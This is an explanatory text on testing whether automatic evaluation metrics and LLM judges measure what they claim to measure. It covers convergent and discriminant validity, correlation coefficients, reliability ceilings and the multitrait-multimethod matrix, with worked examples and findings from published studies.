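# Testing whether an automatic evaluation metric measures what it claims: convergent and discriminant validity, tie rates and discriminative power

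## What a metric claims and what could count against it

An automatic evaluation metric scores a generated text, often using the text's input (an article to summarise, a sentence to translate) or a human-written reference text. Developers rely on such metrics because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Evaluating the metrics themselves is called meta-evaluation. It borrows many ideas from psychological and educational testing, where the same problem arose decades earlier.

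Suppose a program takes a news article and a machine-written summary of it, and returns 0.71 for coherence. Whoever reports that score is claiming that summaries with higher scores are more coherent. But the score could instead come from the summary's length, its grammar or its word overlap with a reference summary. Testing the claim means working out how the scores should behave if they reflect coherence, and how they would behave if they reflect something else.

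Published definitions of coherence differ. A judging prompt in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) defines it as structure and organisation, with sentences that build on one another. The criterion in the prompt from *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) is whether the sentences "fit together and sound natural". A summary made of smooth sentences in a jumbled order should lose many points under the first definition but may lose fewer under the second. The same evidence could therefore support a metric's score under one definition and count against it under the other.

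### Kinds of metric

The oldest metrics in common use count shared words. ROUGE, the usual choice for summarisation, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one or more references. BLEU, which comes from translation, measures how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, shows that such scores can be far off for single sentences. One Chinese-to-English output with a person's name left in Chinese characters scored 0.707 because the rest of the very short sentence matched the reference, while a sound paraphrase about falling electricity demand scored 0.066.

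Embedding metrics do not require exact matches. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced BERTScore, which compares each token (a word or piece of a word) in the output with the tokens in the reference. It compares their contextual embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a language model that represent a word as used in its sentence.

Trained regression metrics learn from human ratings. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict human judgements of a translation from the source sentence, the translation and a reference. MetricX-25, a more recent metric of this kind, builds on a 12-billion-parameter language model. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes its two-stage training on two types of human translation rating.

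An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. The prompt typically defines the quality being judged and gives a scale, often 1 to 5.

### Constructs, criteria and reliability

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the standard vocabulary for this problem. A construct is an attribute that can't be observed directly but should be reflected in test results. They had anxiety and intelligence in mind, but coherence is a construct in the same sense. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

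Criterion validity is narrower than construct validity. It is agreement with a standard that people accept as correct, usually expert ratings. If the 0.71 were meant only to predict certain experts' ratings, comparing it with those ratings would be enough to judge it. Cronbach and Meehl held that construct validity is relevant whenever no available criterion is fully adequate, and they warned that a criterion may be "no more valid than the test". In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, so a test result that differs from the rating is not necessarily wrong.

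Cronbach and Meehl give a hypothetical example that is a useful pattern for text metrics. A test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but it is ambiguous evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, since the test might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl then add that the test correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and that average scores fall in a sensible order across four diagnostic groups. Correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend. The anxiety interpretation depends on all of these findings together, including the negligible correlations.

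Reliability is a separate matter. It is the share of the variation in scores that is not random measurement error. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, write an observed score as a true score plus error, so that

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of observed scores}}$$

METEOR, another word-matching metric, had an estimated reliability of 0.966 across 100 articles. System averages had a standard deviation of 0.38, which gives a typical error of 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07. A smaller gap between two systems deserves little attention. Low reliability also limits validity, because random error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them.

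High reliability does not guarantee validity. A thermometer stuck at one reading is perfectly consistent but does not measure temperature. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven LLM judges decide whether scientific claims overreach their evidence. The judges kept the same verdict on 94.5% of edits that changed only the wording, but they changed their verdict on only 31.9% of edits that human annotators confirmed had changed how far the claim reached.

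### Human ratings

The simpler of the two forms of human rating that recur in this literature is a scale. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts and crowd workers rate summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (the choice of important content). One summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped said the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". On average, the experts gave this summary 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4 for both. Translation researchers also use a scale from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment.

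The other form is an error count. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, or MQM, professional translators mark each error in a segment, usually a sentence, and grade its severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) assigns 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor one and 0.1 to a minor punctuation error, while a segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. A translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7. Even this careful standard depends on a choice of weights. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5 because it best balanced stable rankings against the ability to tell systems apart.

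The choice of raters can overturn a result. In the Chinese-to-English data, crowd workers ranked a human translation last of the nine outputs they scored, while MQM raters ranked it second of ten. Freitag and colleagues also found that some embedding-based metrics agreed with MQM better than crowd workers did, so a metric validated against crowd ratings might measure quality better than those ratings do.

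Ratings and metric scores can be used at item level, for single outputs, or at system level, averaged over all of one system's outputs. Wei reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 at system level but below 0.5 at segment level. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores, so a strong system-level result is no reason to trust a score of 0.71 for a single summary.

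### Three correlation coefficients

Most meta-evaluations report one of three coefficients, all ranging from −1 to 1. An invented example has five summaries, each with an expert rating and a metric score. Summary D is the one with 0.71.

| Summary | Expert rating | Metric score | Rank by rating | Rank by metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0.48 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 |
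| D | 4 | 0.71 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 0.69 | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum uv}{\sqrt{\sum u^2 \cdot \sum v^2}}$$

where u is a summary's deviation from the mean rating and v its deviation from the mean metric score. The mean rating is 3 and the mean metric score is 0.60. The products of the deviations add up to 0.57, the squared deviations to 10 for the ratings and 0.041 for the metric, so r = 0.57 / √0.41 = 0.89.

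Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a summary's two ranks and n is the number of summaries. Here, four of the five summaries have ranks that differ by one, so Σd² = 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.80.

Kendall's correlation compares two rankings pair by pair. Five summaries make ten pairs. The metric orders eight of them as the expert does and reverses two (A and B, D and E), so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Rankings with ties need an adjusted version of the formula.

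Pearson's coefficient is 0.89, Spearman's 0.80 and Kendall's 0.60 on the same data, so one study's Pearson shouldn't be compared directly with another's Kendall. The coefficients also react differently to extreme values. If D's score rose from 0.71 to 0.99, the ranks would stay the same, and so would Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, but Pearson's would drop to 0.66. Five scores are also very few. Of their 120 possible orderings, 14 get at least eight of the ten pairs right, so a random ordering would do at least as well as this metric about 12% of the time.

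### Why agreement with human ratings is not enough

The usual test of a metric is its correlation with human ratings, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) observes that this is also the typical evidence of validity for LLM judges. For example, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 before comparing a judge's agreement with that of human annotators. The invented metric above would meet this threshold, which comes from a convention for calling correlations "very strong".

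Human ratings may mix constructs. Xiao and colleagues re-analysed the SummEval experts' ratings and found that a single expert's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, not much lower than the 0.69 to 0.81 between two different experts' scores for coherence. The experts' coherence and relevance scores may therefore have partly measured the same thing. A metric trained on such ratings would reproduce the mixture, and validating the metric against them would not reveal the problem.

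A metric may also correlate with ratings of one quality because it measures another. If fluency and coherence correlate at 0.7 in a set of summaries, a metric that measured fluency perfectly and ignored coherence would still correlate at 0.7 with coherence. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Xiao and colleagues examined G-Eval, an LLM judge that ran on GPT-4. The scores it gave when prompted to rate coherence correlated at 0.65 with experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with both their fluency and their relevance ratings.

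Very crude measures can do well in the same way. Fabbri and colleagues measured the length of the passages each summary copied from its article. At system level, this measure had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with expert ratings of factual consistency, higher than all but two of the metrics they tested. Copying keeps facts intact, which explains the correlation, but the measure would penalise a system that paraphrased accurately. In paired comparisons, Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, so agreement with those labels is weak evidence that a judge has responded to the intended quality.

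### The checks, and three names that sound alike

The remaining checks each put the claim at risk in a different way:

- A metric with convergent validity agrees with other measures of the same construct, or of a closely related one.
- A metric with discriminant validity agrees less with measures of different constructs; the full comparison uses a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.
- A search for method effects looks for agreement that comes from how two measures work, for example a shared preference for long answers.
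- Discriminative power is the share of system pairs between which the metric finds a statistically significant difference.
- The tie rate is the share of paired comparisons in which both outputs get the same score.
- A known-groups test checks whether the metric correctly orders texts or systems whose order of quality the tester fixed in advance, such as a summary and a copy with its sentences shuffled.

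Discriminative power and the tie rate describe how finely a metric separates systems or outputs, regardless of what it measures. A metric that counted characters would rarely give two outputs the same score and might separate most systems.

Discriminant validity and discriminative power are easily confused because their names are similar. Discriminant validity, which Xiao and colleagues call divergent validity, means that a metric does not simply track a different construct, as a coherence metric would if it just followed fluency. Discriminative power is the ability to tell systems apart, and a metric can have it while ranking them in the wrong order. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a metric can pass another test and still lack this power. On open-ended questions from Reddit, embedding similarity clearly distinguished answers to the right question from answers to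 a randomly chosen one, yet gave five language models almost identical scores.

The discrimination parameter belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, and describes a single test question. In the common two-parameter model, a system of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a its discrimination. The larger a is, the more sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b. A high value shows that a question separates stronger from weaker systems on whatever ability the test measures. Whether that ability is the intended one remains open.

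### How often anyone presents the evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. Of the benchmark articles, 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity. Even an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users want could count as evidence. Some articles (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which was the closest thing in the review to convergent evidence. A human baseline appeared in 32.4%, a comparison with a more realistic setting in 31.2%, and uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0%. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

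These figures only partly concern the scoring of free text, because a benchmark combines a task with a metric and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review used exact matching at least in part. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) is more directly relevant. It surveyed 110 papers on text generation from 2023 and found 634 uses of automatic metrics, with BLEU and ROUGE the most common. The papers gave no reason for choosing the metric in 76.9% of cases, and in five cases the stated reason was that it correlates with human judgements.

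## Convergent validity and agreement with related measures

Convergent evidence usually comes from human ratings, but other measures can also provide it. For example, a coherence metric should give higher scores to summaries whose sentences readers can more easily put back in order after shuffling. This task depends on coherence but doesn't use a rating scale.

### The procedure

1. Name the construct and write down its definition.
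2. Choose other measures of that construct that work differently from the metric and from each other.
3. Score the same outputs with all of them.
4. Correlate the scores, having decided beforehand how to group the outputs.
5. Report an interval with each correlation.

Two measures with the same name may not measure the same construct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that the "correctness" ratings in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated assistant replies, correlate at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. A metric that agrees with the correctness ratings may therefore be measuring how good a reply seems in general.

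The second step matters because two measures that work alike can agree because of their shared method. Measuring what readers do with a text helps address this problem. *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (Reiter and Belz, 2009) describes an experiment on data from neonatal intensive care. Participants preferred graphs to written summaries but were more likely to make correct decisions from the summaries, so preference ratings alone would have favoured the less useful presentation.

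A bootstrap is the common way to compute a confidence interval for the correlation. It draws inputs at random with replacement, keeps all the outputs for each drawn input, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting correlations form the interval. Drawing single outputs instead would treat 16 summaries of one article as 16 independent pieces of evidence, which usually makes the interval too narrow. Correct intervals can still be wide, and *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metric validation, cites resampling work on summarisation that found this.

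Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used this clustered bootstrap on the 1,600 SummEval summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowd workers. Whether an LLM judge looked valid depended on which group it was compared with. Its coherence scores correlated at 0.568 with the experts' average rating but at only 0.030 with the crowd workers', a difference of 0.538 (interval 0.471 to 0.599). Over a 64-fold increase in the judge's size, average agreement with experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

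### How grouping changes the result

Suppose N systems each produce an output for the same M inputs. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four ways to correlate metric scores x with human scores z. Pooling puts all N × M outputs into a single correlation. Grouping within inputs computes one correlation per input, across the systems, and averages them. A less common method does the reverse, with one correlation per system across the inputs. System-level correlation uses the N system averages. The within-input and system-level versions are

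$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r\big(x_{\cdot j},\, z_{\cdot j}\big) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{system}} = r\big(\bar{x},\, \bar{z}\big)$$

where x with subscript ·j stands for the N metric scores on input j, and x̄ for the N system averages.

An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Three systems summarise two articles:

| System | Article 1: rating | Article 1: metric | Article 2: rating | Article 2: metric |
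|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.7 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

Pooling the six summaries gives a Pearson correlation of 0.48. Within each article the correlation is −1, and so is the correlation between system averages. On the whole, the second article's summaries are better, perhaps because the article is easier, and the metric scores them higher. But it ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order.

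Human ratings can also vary more with the source article than with the system that wrote the summary. In Narayanan's analysis, the article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd workers' ratings, and the system for about 1%, no more than chance would produce. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings. A metric could agree with the crowd workers by tracking differences between articles and still be useless for choosing a system.

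Gao and colleagues ranked 32 metrics under all twelve combinations of the four groupings and the three usual coefficients. On SummEval, no two combinations gave the same ranking, and rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when only the coefficient did. Pooling with Pearson's coefficient gave the most repeatable rankings across random halves of the inputs. This stability is an advantage, but the table above shows that a pooled correlation can still measure the wrong thing. Choosing the best of several outputs for one input requires the within-input correlation, and choosing between systems requires the system-level one.

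### Outlying systems

System-level correlations are often computed from only 10 to 20 systems, so one very bad system, which almost any metric scores low, can determine the result. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed this in *Tangled up in BLEU* with data from the 2019 metrics competition of the Conference on Machine Translation. For English to German, YiSi-2, an embedding metric that compares a translation with its source, correlated at 0.92 with human scores across 22 systems, but at −0.01 without two outliers. Removing outliers also lowered BLEU's correlation, from 0.97 to 0.81 on the same data and from 0.85 to 0.58 for English to Kazakh.

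Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores s alone:

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\,\big|s - \text{median}(s)\big| \qquad\qquad z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

They discard systems whose z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Suppose seven systems have human scores of 40, 70, 72, 73, 75, 76 and 78. The median is 73 and the median distance from it is 3, so MAD is 4.45 and the worst system has z = −7.4. The more familiar rule, based on the mean and standard deviation, would miss this outlier because the score of 40 lowers the mean to 69 and raises the standard deviation to 13, which puts the system only 2.2 standard deviations below the mean.

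The rule ignores the metric's scores because, when the metric and humans rate a system very differently, the metric may be wrong, and removing the system would hide the evidence. Outliers can also lower a correlation. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a poor system a very high score, and its correlation with human scores was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. It is therefore best to report the correlation both with and without outliers.

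Correlations computed on small sets of systems are unstable even without an outlier. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Yet developers mostly need to compare close competitors. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) restricted the calculation to pairs of systems whose automatic scores differed by the small amounts common in practice, and their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgements was near 0. They also recommend scoring each system on the full test set, not only on the summaries that people rated, because this makes the estimate more precise without additional human work.

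### The ceiling that unreliability sets

The true-score-plus-error model, known as classical test theory, shows how much random error weakens a correlation. Write the metric's score as X = T + E and the human rating as Y = U + F, each a true score plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they contribute nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which therefore equals the covariance of T and U. But they do add to the variance of each measure. By the definition of reliability, the standard deviation of T is that of X multiplied by the square root of X's reliability, and likewise for U and Y. Putting this into the definition of a correlation gives

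$$r_{XY} = \frac{\text{cov}(T,U)}{\text{SD}(X)\,\text{SD}(Y)} = r_{TU}\,\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Y}$$

The correlation between true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation between a metric and ratings cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, apart from chance variation in a sample. If the metric's reliability is 0.9 and the ratings' reliability is 0.6, the maximum is √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73.

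Rearranging the formula gives the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. An observed correlation of 0.55 becomes 0.55 / 0.735 = 0.75, an estimate of how strongly the two measures would correlate without random error. The corrected figure depends heavily on the reliabilities. If the ratings' reliability were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the same 0.55 would become 0.92. A corrected value above 1 means something is wrong. For example, a reliability estimate may be too low, or the two measures may share errors. The correction does not improve the metric itself, and anyone who uses the metric still gets the uncorrected scores.

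If the metric is assumed to have no random error, as is common, the ceiling on its correlation with the ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, estimates this ceiling from the spread of ratings on each item, even when some items have more ratings or noisier ones than others. The method needs at least three ratings per item, and Cumlin suggests at least 50 items. An automatic speech-quality metric correlated at 0.873 with listeners' ratings, against a ceiling of 0.954. For clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392 and the ceiling to 0.701. Noisy ratings thus explain part of the drop in correlation, but the large remaining gap below the ceiling is due to the metric.

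The highest correlation a metric could reach with averaged human ratings can be well above what a single rater achieves. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters judged the fluency of second-language speakers. Their average rating was so reliable that a perfect predictor could correlate with it at 0.99, but a single trained rater reached only 0.62. A metric that scored 0.70 would therefore beat an individual rater and still be far below the 0.99 ceiling.

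The correction also cannot establish that the ratings measure the intended construct. For coherence, Narayanan estimated reliabilities of 0.79 for the expert average and 0.83 for the crowd average, so both groups appear reliable. Dividing by the square root of each group's reliability raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03. We cannot tell from these figures which group was rating coherence. The experts' reliability may also be overestimated, because they could see one another's first-round scores before settling on their own.

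### Applying the theory to LLM judges

The correction also needs the metric's reliability, which is hard to estimate for an LLM judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects to statistics computed from a single run of one judge under one prompt. In such a run, the answers and checklist items vary but the judge and prompt do not, so the judge's errors are mixed with the other variation and no formula can separate them.

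Zhu tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge of constructed answers to science questions. Each question had a ten-item checklist, and Zhu built the answers from its items, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the items. Zhu then computed KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that reflects how consistently yes-or-no items rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no errors would have appeared about as unreliable.

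KR-20 depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, widening the range of quality among the answers raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The clustering of the judge's errors within answers and questions also raised KR-20, to 0.522 from the average of 0.470 it would have had if the errors had been independent.

The judge's total scores correlated at 0.921 with the correct totals. If 0.5223 were the judge's reliability, correcting for unreliability would give a correlation of 0.921/√0.5223 = 1.27, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1.

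The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy are similarly misleading as measures of how often a pass-or-fail decision is right. With a pass mark of five items, the judge's decisions were right 92.8% of the time, but its dependability index was 0.600 and its Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.812. Error-free verdicts scored lower still, at 0.543 and 0.781. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the checklist as a random sample of possible items, so it counts variation due to which items were drawn as error.

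Running the same prompt repeatedly measures only the randomness in the judge's output, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time will seem highly reliable. Zhu recommends varying the wording of the prompt or obtaining correct labels, and computing any reliability coefficient on the correct labels as well as on the judge's verdicts. Error rates are even more informative. This judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The experiment covers one judge and 13 questions, and checking for known sentences is easier than most judging. The main objection does not depend on those details, because it follows from having only one judge and one prompt.

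### When agreement is worth little

Automatic metrics often agree with each other more than with people. Reiter and Belz report an early case from a shared task on generating phrases that identify an object, where the automatic metrics tended to correlate with each other but none correlated significantly with how fast or accurately people found the object. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), sentence-level correlations between automatic metrics were 0.78 or higher, while most of their correlations with human ratings were between 0.49 and 0.59.

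Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, compared automatic metrics and human ratings on nine datasets from dialogue, image description, summarisation and translation. For each input, they calculated the share of system pairs that two measures ranked in different orders. On average, this share was 0.20 for two automatic metrics, 0.16 for two criteria rated by humans, and 0.35 for an automatic metric and a human-rated criterion. The equivalent Kendall correlations are 0.60, 0.68 and 0.30. Colombo and colleagues also trained a model to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics together. Its correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.4.

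Close agreement among the human criteria doesn't prove that they are better measures, since human ratings can mix constructs. The agreement among the automatic metrics is the more useful finding, because it means that reporting BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore together provides much less evidence than three independent measures would.

LLM judges agree with human scores more closely than earlier automatic metrics did, but they still agree more with one another than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges and Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities over permitted answers, on seven sets of essays, dialogues and replies. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with one another (0.38 to 0.70) than with the human labels (0.18 to 0.53). But on four of the six sets with several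 raters per item, the judges agreed with the labels better than a single rater agreed with the other raters.

Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noise in the human labels could produce the same pattern. A shared tendency among the judges to score low could also produce it. On one set of learners' essays, people put 36.3% of their labels in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

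Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, turn such overlap into an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Their ten judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, were correlated at ρ = 0.206, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

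More accurate judges do not necessarily provide more independent evidence. Hossain and colleagues tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that were each 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark. The models' errors correlated at 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. When accurate judges agree, they are usually right, but a second judge's agreement adds little evidence. Agreement with a measure whose errors have other causes, such as readers' success on a task, is stronger evidence.

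### Redundancy and added variance

A metric that agrees perfectly with an older one has the highest possible convergent correlation but adds no information. It may still be worth having if it takes less compute or needs no reference texts, but it can't correct any of the older metric's mistakes.

To find out what a new metric adds, researchers can predict human ratings from the old metric alone and then from both together. The share of the variance in the ratings that a prediction explains is called R². The new metric's contribution is

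$$\Delta R^2 = R^2(\text{old and new}) - R^2(\text{old})$$

Suppose the old and the new metric each correlate at 0.5 with human ratings, so each alone explains 25% of the variance in those ratings. If the metrics correlate at 0.9 with each other, together they explain 26.3%, so the new metric adds 1.3 percentage points. If they correlate at only 0.3, together they explain 38.5%, so the new metric adds 13.5 points. A table of correlations with human ratings would show the same 0.5 for the new metric in both cases.

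Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, applied this test to 32 metrics for evaluating how well a model rewrites a text in the style of another. Native speakers of ten languages rated the results on four qualities, including leakage, in which content from the style example slips into the rewritten text. Adding proprietary LLM judges to the other types of metric raised the R² for leakage by 0.22 to 0.37, while adding those types to the proprietary judges raised it by only about 0.02. String-comparison metrics and small open models used as judges were largely redundant. The exception among the simpler metrics was LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, which raised the R² for leakage by 0.20 when added to the open-weight judges.

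For style, by contrast, no metric contributed more than about 0.1 of unique variance. But a model trained to combine all the metrics scored 0.78, compared with 0.43 for the best individual metric, on a scale where 0 means always predicting the average rating and 1 means agreeing with the consensus as well as a single annotator does. Many small contributions added up, so a low ΔR² is a weak reason to drop a metric when the others are weak too. Training the combined model requires human ratings in every language.

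Colombo and colleagues propose that designers of new metrics should aim for low similarity to existing metrics as well as high correlation with human judgements. The second condition is essential because a metric that ranked systems at random would order half of all pairs differently from any other metric, and so would look more distinctive than human ratings do. ΔR² largely avoids this problem, because random scores explain almost none of the variance in human ratings. Even random scores raise R² slightly in a small sample, though, so the gain needs a confidence interval or a check on new data. ΔR² also depends on the quality of the ratings, since a metric can raise it by predicting the raters' biases.

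### Failing to find a difference

Developers sometimes want to show that a cheaper metric is as good as an established one. *LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) presents 13 metrics for agents that answer questions about data with a chart and a written explanation. Unlike their earlier versions, these metrics need no reference answers. Palani and Setlur scored 120 responses with both versions of each metric and compared how well the two correlated with expert ratings. They used Steiger's Z-test, which is designed for comparing two correlations that share a variable. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference on 11 of the 13 metrics.

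That result is weaker than it sounds, because the study had only 120 responses and would have needed about 400 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two correlations. It would probably have missed a real difference of that size, so Palani and Setlur do not claim equivalence. The study does support the more modest claim that the new metrics improve on measures of textual similarity. Their median correlation with the experts was 0.60, compared with 0.18 for BLEU, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.46 for BERTScore.

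Showing equivalence requires a different test. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for accuracy with a margin of five percentage points, although they chose the margin after seeing the data. Of 27 comparisons between Jev and an LLM judge, 8 showed a significant difference. Of the other 19, only 8 met the standard for equivalence and 11 were inconclusive.

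Two metrics with equal correlations may not be interchangeable. The two versions of Palani and Setlur's metric gave clearly different scores to the same response in 36 cases. Annotators attributed 44% of these cases to valid alternative answers, 32% to differences in phrasing and 24% to true errors.

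## Discriminant validity and the multitrait-multimethod matrix

A metric can agree well with other measures of its construct and agree just as well with measures of something else. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike found this pattern in a test of social intelligence. Three parts of the test correlated at 0.28 with one another on average, but at 0.36 with three parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to believe they measured a separate social ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite this as the classic case of a test invalidated by high correlations rather than low ones. They proposed measuring several constructs, which they called traits, with each of several methods and putting the correlations in a table.

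### Four kinds of cell and four criteria

Campbell and Fiske treated every score as the joint product of a construct and a method. An expert's rating of coherence reflects the summary's coherence, but it also reflects the expert's habits. If one expert's coherence and fluency ratings correlate at 0.60, the two qualities may really go together in these summaries, or the expert may give similar numbers to everything. One method alone cannot settle which. With at least two constructs and two methods, the table contains four kinds of cell:

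| Construct | Method | Campbell and Fiske's term | What can produce the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | The construct and the method |
| Same | Different | Monotrait-heteromethod (validity) | The construct |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | The method, and any real link between the constructs |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | Only a real link between the constructs |

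The last column assumes that the methods have no biases in common. Campbell and Fiske then set four criteria, in this order:

1. Measures of the same construct by different methods correlate significantly, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of these validity correlations is higher than the correlations between measures that share neither construct nor method.
3. Each is also higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method.
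4. The constructs show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods measure them. If coherence is closer to relevance than to fluency in experts' ratings, the same should hold for a judge's scores.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the rest concern discriminant validity. Many measures fail the third criterion. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test's low reliability (0.28) explains only part of the gap.

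If two methods share a bias, all the correlations between them rise, including those between measures of the same construct. Comparing the correlations with one another still works, but their absolute size no longer means much. Campbell and Fiske therefore advise choosing methods that are as independent as possible.

One check of the fourth criterion, in a study of clinical psychologists, correlated two lists of between-trait correlations, one from teammates' ratings and the other from self-ratings. The result was 0.84, where a value near 1 means that the traits correlate in much the same pattern in both sets of ratings. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe this calculation as a general index of similarity between methods.

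### A judge that passes and a judge that fails

Suppose experts and two LLM judges, A and B, score the same summaries for coherence and fluency. The numbers are invented, and those in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Experts: coherence | Experts: fluency | Judge A: coherence | Judge A: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: coherence | (0.90) | | | |
| Experts: fluency | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Judge A: coherence | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.92) | |
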